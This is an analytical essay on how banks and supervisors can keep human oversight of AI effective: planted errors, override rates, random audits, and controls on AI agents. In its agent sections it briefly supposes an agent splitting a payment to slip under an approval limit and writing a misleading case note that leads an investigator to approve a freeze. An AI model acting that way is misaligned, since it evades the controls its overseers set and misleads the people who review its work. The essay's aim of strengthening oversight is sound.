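The best argument for supervisors' use of AI is that they could never read all the material without it. Machado counts "reading at scale" among its largest benefits, and the advantage could be very large for finding contradictions between documents. Suppose a bank sends 300 documents a year. One is a plan for a cash shortage that relies on a credit line, and another contains a contract showing that the credit line expires in March. A supervisor who reads 30 documents at random has about a 1% chance of seeing both. An LLM that compares all 300 and notices half of the contradictions has a 50% chance of catching this one.

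Experienced supervisors don't choose documents at random, so they would do better than 1%. Comparing all 44,850 possible pairs among 300 documents also produces false alarms. If the LLM wrongly flags one pair in 100, staff will have nearly 450 false alarms to clear. They would need to rank the flagged pairs, and the important one could end up near the bottom. Even so, the comparison could help them find a contradiction that sampling would almost certainly miss.

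Current models are also harder to mislead with word choice than word lists are. In a study published in May 2026, the ECB compared dictionary methods with newer language models on its own financial stability reviews from 2004 to 2025. The GPT-based models were better at isolating explicit statements about risk, according to Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks* (2026). But the ECB writes those reviews to warn about risks. A bank has less reason to be explicit about its own weaknesses, so the test probably overstates how well the models would read banks' submissions.

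The advantage may also shrink as banks adapt. A bank can run the same comparison before it submits anything, find the expired credit line and then either renew it, which makes the bank safer, or remove the sentence about it, which only makes the documents consistent. Supervisors have often benefited from contradictions between reports that different departments wrote and nobody reconciled. If one LLM writes all the reports from one database, they will contain fewer contradictions, whether or not the bank has fewer problems.

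Supervisors therefore gain most from reading at scale when they read material that nobody wrote for them, such as loan records, payment data and customers' complaints. In the mortgage example, software could compare the loan amount with the property value in all 1,000 records and count the 400 exceptions in seconds, without using an LLM or relying on the bank's description of its policy.

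## Which safeguards make human oversight effective?

A supervisor who reads a bank's raw records can find what the bank's report leaves out, but she also has to notice the problem and be able to act on it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, considers oversight meaningful if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", according to the June draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The FSB finalised these non-binding recommendations in October. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a research framework, adds that oversight should reduce the risks that people introduce when they intervene. A safeguard that only makes loan officers disagree more often with the software could therefore do harm.

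### Links from each claim to its source

When each statement in a memo links to its source passage, the reader can compare the two. This works well for catching invented or misread facts, but checking 80 claims at a minute each takes 80 minutes. If four of the claims are wrong, checking 20 at random will find at least one of them about 69% of the time. An analyst will usually do better by checking the ten or so claims on which the decision depends.

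Links from the memo to the file can't show what the memo leaves out, but a bank could partly make up for this by listing the sections of the file that the memo never cites. An analyst who sees that the wholesaler's memo cites nothing from a section called "Guarantees" has a reason to read that section.

Seeing more of the software's work doesn't necessarily help people check it better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people verify an AI agent's work. Participants who saw a long list of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A bank that tests a new display by asking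 analysts whether it helped might therefore get a misleadingly positive answer.

### A human judgement before the AI's

A loan officer can also record her own view before the software shows its proposal. She reads Anna's file, writes "approve, risk about 5%", and only then sees the score. If she changes her mind, she notes why.

Having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The stock analysts whose forecasts improved an AI's forecast had not seen that forecast. But the lending experiments described earlier did not compare this order with the reverse, so it is uncertain how much loan officers would gain.

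An officer who judges a file before seeing the AI's proposal has to read the original file, since a judgement based on the AI's summary isn't independent of the AI. This takes up most of the time the software saves, so a bank might require it for only one randomly chosen file in ten. The bank would then also learn how much the software influences its officers. If they agree with the AI on 82% of the files they judge before seeing its proposal and on 97% of the others, seeing the proposal changes their answer in about 15 files out of 100. The bank would still need data on outcomes to know whether those changes are improvements.

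### A second reader for grave cases

A second reader, like a second AI system, adds most when she doesn't share the first one's blind spots. So she needs the original file as well as the memo, and she shouldn't see the first reader's conclusion until she has reached her own.

Whether a second reading pays for itself depends on the size of the loan. Reading the wholesaler's file might take four hours and cost €320, at €80 an hour. Finding the guarantee would spare the bank an expected loss of €26,400. If a second reader finds half of such omissions, the reading pays for itself when more than about one memo in 41 still contains such an omission after the first review. On a loan of €10,000, the same error costs the bank only €132 on average, so a second reading can't pay for itself.

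This calculation includes only the bank's money. When a supervisor wrongly rejects a candidate like Jorge or wrongly brings charges against an adviser, that person suffers much of the harm, which justifies a second reader even if the institution gains nothing.

### Time and authority to disagree

Under the framework the OCC issued to its bank examiners in November, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change the AI's output. Clicking an approval button may not be enough, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*.

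The simplest way to protect reviewers' capacity is to limit how many files they review each day. An officer who spends 25 minutes on each file and reviews for six hours can handle 14 a day. In the earlier example, the bank with the widest review band refers 370 applications to its officers, which would take one officer about 26 working days. The Chinese lender's officers added less profit during their busiest hours. This finding supports a limit but doesn't show whether it should be 14 files a day or 30.

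The bank also needs a rule for files that exceed the limit. If applications rise by half, it can hire more officers, make applicants wait or refer fewer files for review. If it has no limit, it may do none of these, and each review will get shorter without anyone deciding that it should.

Authority depends partly on how much work it takes to disagree. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of reasons and a manager's signature, even a conscientious officer will probably disagree only about glaring errors. Asking for a short reason either way would remove most of that difference, though it would add some writing to every case. The FSB's draft also suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions, although a similar incentive had mixed effects at the Chinese lender.

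None of this helps if the reviewer is content with a bad proposal. Some bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment may have been content with a discriminatory one. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight* (2025) lists "fitting intentions" as well as expertise among an operator's needs. A bank can't easily test intentions, but it can compare how often officers reverse refusals for men and for women with similar files.

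### Practice without the tool

Regular work without AI is meant to prevent deskilling. Analysts, for example, probably need to look for hidden guarantees without AI from time to time to stay able to find them.

If an analyst handles ten files a week, at two hours each with AI and five without, doing one of them without AI raises her weekly total from 20 hours to 23, or by 15%. None of the experiments described earlier tested whether one unaided file in ten is enough to keep a skill, or whether the skill would have faded otherwise. The extra time is easier to justify because the unaided files can also be the ones on which she records her judgement first, and because she will be better prepared to take over if the AI provider has an outage.

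### Known errors, planted to test reviewers

A bank can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by adding errors to the cases they review. It might remove a guarantee from a memo or change a proposed refusal to an approval, then count how many of these errors the reviewers report. The test also has to include correct cases, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The bank can then measure the share of errors that reviewers correct and the share of correct proposals that they overturn, which together determine whether review helps.

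A test with planted errors gives an imprecise result for one officer. If she catches 30 of 40 errors, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. A bank should therefore be wary of using such a test to rank officers, but it can pool the results of a whole team.

Planted errors may also help people stay alert. In the earlier example, a supervisor who reads two summaries a day encounters a real omission about once every five months. If testers planted an omission in one of every 40 summaries, she would also encounter a planted one about once a month. Whether this would help her catch more real omissions depends on how similar they are to the planted ones. If testers always remove guarantees, she will learn to look for missing guarantees and may still overlook a missing lawsuit.

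The main danger of planting errors to test reviewers is that an error could affect a real customer. Using closed cases avoids this, although staff may recognise them. On live cases, someone has to remove the error before the decision takes effect, even if the reviewer missed it. The FSB's draft recommends assessing whether overseers are effective. IMDA, a Singaporean authority, recommends regular audits of human oversight in its framework for AI agents, which is not specific to finance. Planting errors is one of the few ways to assess oversight without waiting years for outcomes.

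### How to read an override rate

The FSB's draft also advises firms to track overrides and to investigate both reviewers who always approve and reviewers who override so often that something seems to be wrong. The rate alone won't tell a firm what is wrong, as four invented banks with 1,000 cases each show:

| Bank | Overrides | Errors the AI made | Errors corrected | Right proposals overturned | Right decisions in the end |
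|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 996 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 900 |
| C | 120 | 150 | 105 | 15 | 940 |
| D | 120 | 30 | 15 | 105 | 880 |

Banks A and B both have an override rate of 1%, but Bank A has an excellent model and attentive officers, while Bank B's officers barely check the model's decisions. Banks C and D both have a rate of 12%, but Bank C's officers are correcting a poor model's mistakes, while Bank D's are making a good model's decisions worse. A manager who sees only the override rates can't tell A from B or C from D. Outcomes would eventually reveal the differences, at least for loans the banks made. Planted errors could do so within weeks, since A's officers should catch about 32 out of 40 and B's about two.

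A change in the override rate can be more informative than its level. If overrides fall from 6% to 1% in a month when the workload doubles and the model stays the same, the officers have probably stopped reading the cases. A similar fall after the bank installs a better model may be harmless.

The FSB's draft also suggests using patterns in overrides to improve the AI. The UK Information Commissioner's Office warns in *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, that reviewers' mistakes can affect the system's future decisions. At Bank B, half of the overrides are wrong, so a model retrained on them would learn as many errors as corrections. A bank therefore needs to check a sample of overrides before treating them as correct.

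### A random check of what nobody opened

Planted errors and override records cover only cases that reach a reviewer. To learn about the rest, an institution has to review some of the cases its software did not flag. The regulator with 10,000 firms could examine some of the 9,425 that its model did not flag.

Imagine that it examines 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no violators. Let p be the share of unflagged firms that are violators. Each firm in the sample is innocent with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n firms are innocent is about

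(1 − p)^n

The regulator can then ask how high p could be before a clean sample became implausible. With 95% confidence, the limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a sample of 300 unflagged firms contains no violators, the share of violators among all unflagged firms is probably below 1%. But 1% of the 9,425 unflagged firms is about 94, almost as many as the 100 violators in the whole example. The model missed 20 of those 100, and a sample of 300 will include none of the 20 about 52% of the time.

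The regulator would have to examine about 1,310 unflagged firms to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20. With the 925 random examinations left over in the earlier example, its chance is about 87%. If it finds none, the limit falls to about 31.

These figures assume that examiners recognise every violator they visit. If they recognise only 70%, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with about 135 violators instead of 94. The regulator also has to choose the firms at random. Examiners who pick the unflagged firms that look most unusual may find more violators, but they cannot use the result to estimate how many remain.

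### What changes with AI agents

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before anyone checks its work, so a review of its final answer can come too late. In a survey of UK financial firms that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, though those firms aren't representative of the whole sector.

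The controls that authorities recommend mostly limit what an agent can do before a person sees its work. Here is how they might apply to one that handles payment alerts:

| Control | What it means for this agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | It can read the customer's account and write case notes, but can't email anyone | A software update gives it a new tool |
| Approval points | An investigator must agree before it freezes an account | She approves on the basis of a misleading case note |
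| Complete logs | The bank records every source it opened, tool it used and action it took | The log is too long for anyone to check |
| Ability to stop | Staff can suspend it at once, and some limits do so automatically | Cases pile up because nobody can take them over |

Human approval is most valuable before an act that the bank can't undo, such as sending money or telling a customer about a report. Closing an alert is also final in effect if nobody reviews closed alerts, even though an investigator can reopen them. A bank should therefore require approval for the riskier closures and review a sample of the others.

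The FSB's draft suggests human approval, or approval by two people, for transactions above a certain value. Such a threshold should apply to totals as well as to single payments, because an agent with a limit of €5,000 could otherwise split a payment of €30,000 into six. Limiting how many payments an agent can send per minute also reduces potential losses. If an error went unnoticed for 15 minutes, an agent sending 20 payments of €5,000 a minute could lose €1.5 million, compared with €150,000 at two payments a minute.

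An AI agent can cause a loss while its software runs perfectly, as the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) recognises, so an alarm that reacts only to crashes would miss it. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC suggests that human involvement could depend on a system's possible consequences, its autonomy, how easily the bank can reverse its actions, and how many cases it handles. Banks may also test how they would suspend the more consequential systems and recover.

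The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in its final report of 15 October. It now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It also dropped its earlier suggestion of treating agents as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This matters for oversight because a manager can reasonably trust an employee more after a year of good work, but an agent's earlier record may no longer be a good guide once it gets a new tool or prompt. Such changes can alter an agent's abilities, according to the final report as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

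The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published a framework in July, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. It covers what an agent may do, how institutions check each action before the agent carries it out, and which records they keep. MAS developed it with financial firms, and it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework is aimed at agents that act, for example by starting payments or approving credit, rather than those that only make recommendations. An agent that drafts a misleading case note for an investigator may therefore fall outside it.

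The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. A payment stopped at an approval point just before it went through would be a good candidate for reporting as a near-miss. Such cases show what the AI agent would have done without the control, which can't be seen in a record of completed transactions.

### Can human review keep up?

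Critics of human review argue that it can't keep up with the number of decisions and should be replaced by testing the system as a whole. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a bank whose fraud systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day. Spending ten seconds on each signal would take nearly 28,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

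An AI agent at this bank proposes new rules for detecting fraud, and the bank's analysts approve every rule before it goes live. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in a year. Other things may also have changed that year, so the agent's share of the improvement is unclear. But the case shows that a bank can keep people involved at a large scale by giving them fewer and more important things to approve.

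Two points besides the arithmetic support the critics. An engineer who finds out why the search tool skips guarantees helps every later borrower, while correcting one memo helps only one. Reviewers can also make a good system worse, as happened at Bank D. A test of the whole system would run the search tool, the LLM and the analyst together on old files, count how often the final decision is right, and show whether the analyst adds anything.

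Grant Thornton's *Responsible AI in Banking* describes a similar shift from checking single models to checking complete systems. One of its tests gives an agent a prompt containing a false assumption to see whether the agent challenges it. Grant Thornton is a consultancy with an interest in such work, but the reasoning for checking complete systems is sound, because a bank can test the LLM and the search tool separately and still miss an error that arises when they work together.

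Whole-system testing also has limits. Under the rule of three, a bank needs about 30,000 test cases without a serious error to be confident that such errors occur in fewer than one case in 10,000. It would have to repeat much of this testing after each major update. AI can do some of the monitoring, and the FSB's draft accepts this as long as firms and individuals remain accountable. However, the monitoring AI may have the same weaknesses as the system it monitors.

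A test also needs correct answers to compare results with. Tests of card-fraud detection usually have them, because the customer says whether she made the payment. No test can establish whether a bank should hold €100 million or €200 million of extra capital, or whether an adviser's explanation is credible. Machado writes that supervision has "no well-defined target function to be optimised". When reasonable people disagree about the goal as well as the facts, the bank or adviser needs someone who can hear their objections, change the decision and answer for it.

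*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets two conditions for such responsibility: the system has to respond to people's reasons, and its behaviour has to be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. The book's example of failure is an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The system did not respond to the constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible when someone was turned away.

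Critics can reply that this person need not review every case. The executive who approved the design and its limits may meet both conditions better than a clerk who confirms 200 refusals an hour and can't change the system. This argument seems right for Anna's car loan, where the bank can measure most errors and a person can review contested refusals. It is less convincing for Jorge, because whether his departure "by mutual agreement" should count against him depends on facts and reasons specific to his case, which nobody could have weighed when designing Heimdall.

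Organisations already seem to vary their arrangements in this way. *Beyond the Principle* (Ozturk and Hartzel, 2026) found three patterns in how organisations oversee generative AI. In one, people verify what the AI recommends. In another, people do the main work and the AI contributes at set points. In the third, the AI carries out the steps while people supervise at checkpoints and handle exceptions. Ozturk and Hartzel link the choice to six characteristics of the task and argue that uniform oversight fails. However, their framework describes what organisations consider workable, and a bank can find an arrangement workable even if its reviewers miss most of the errors.
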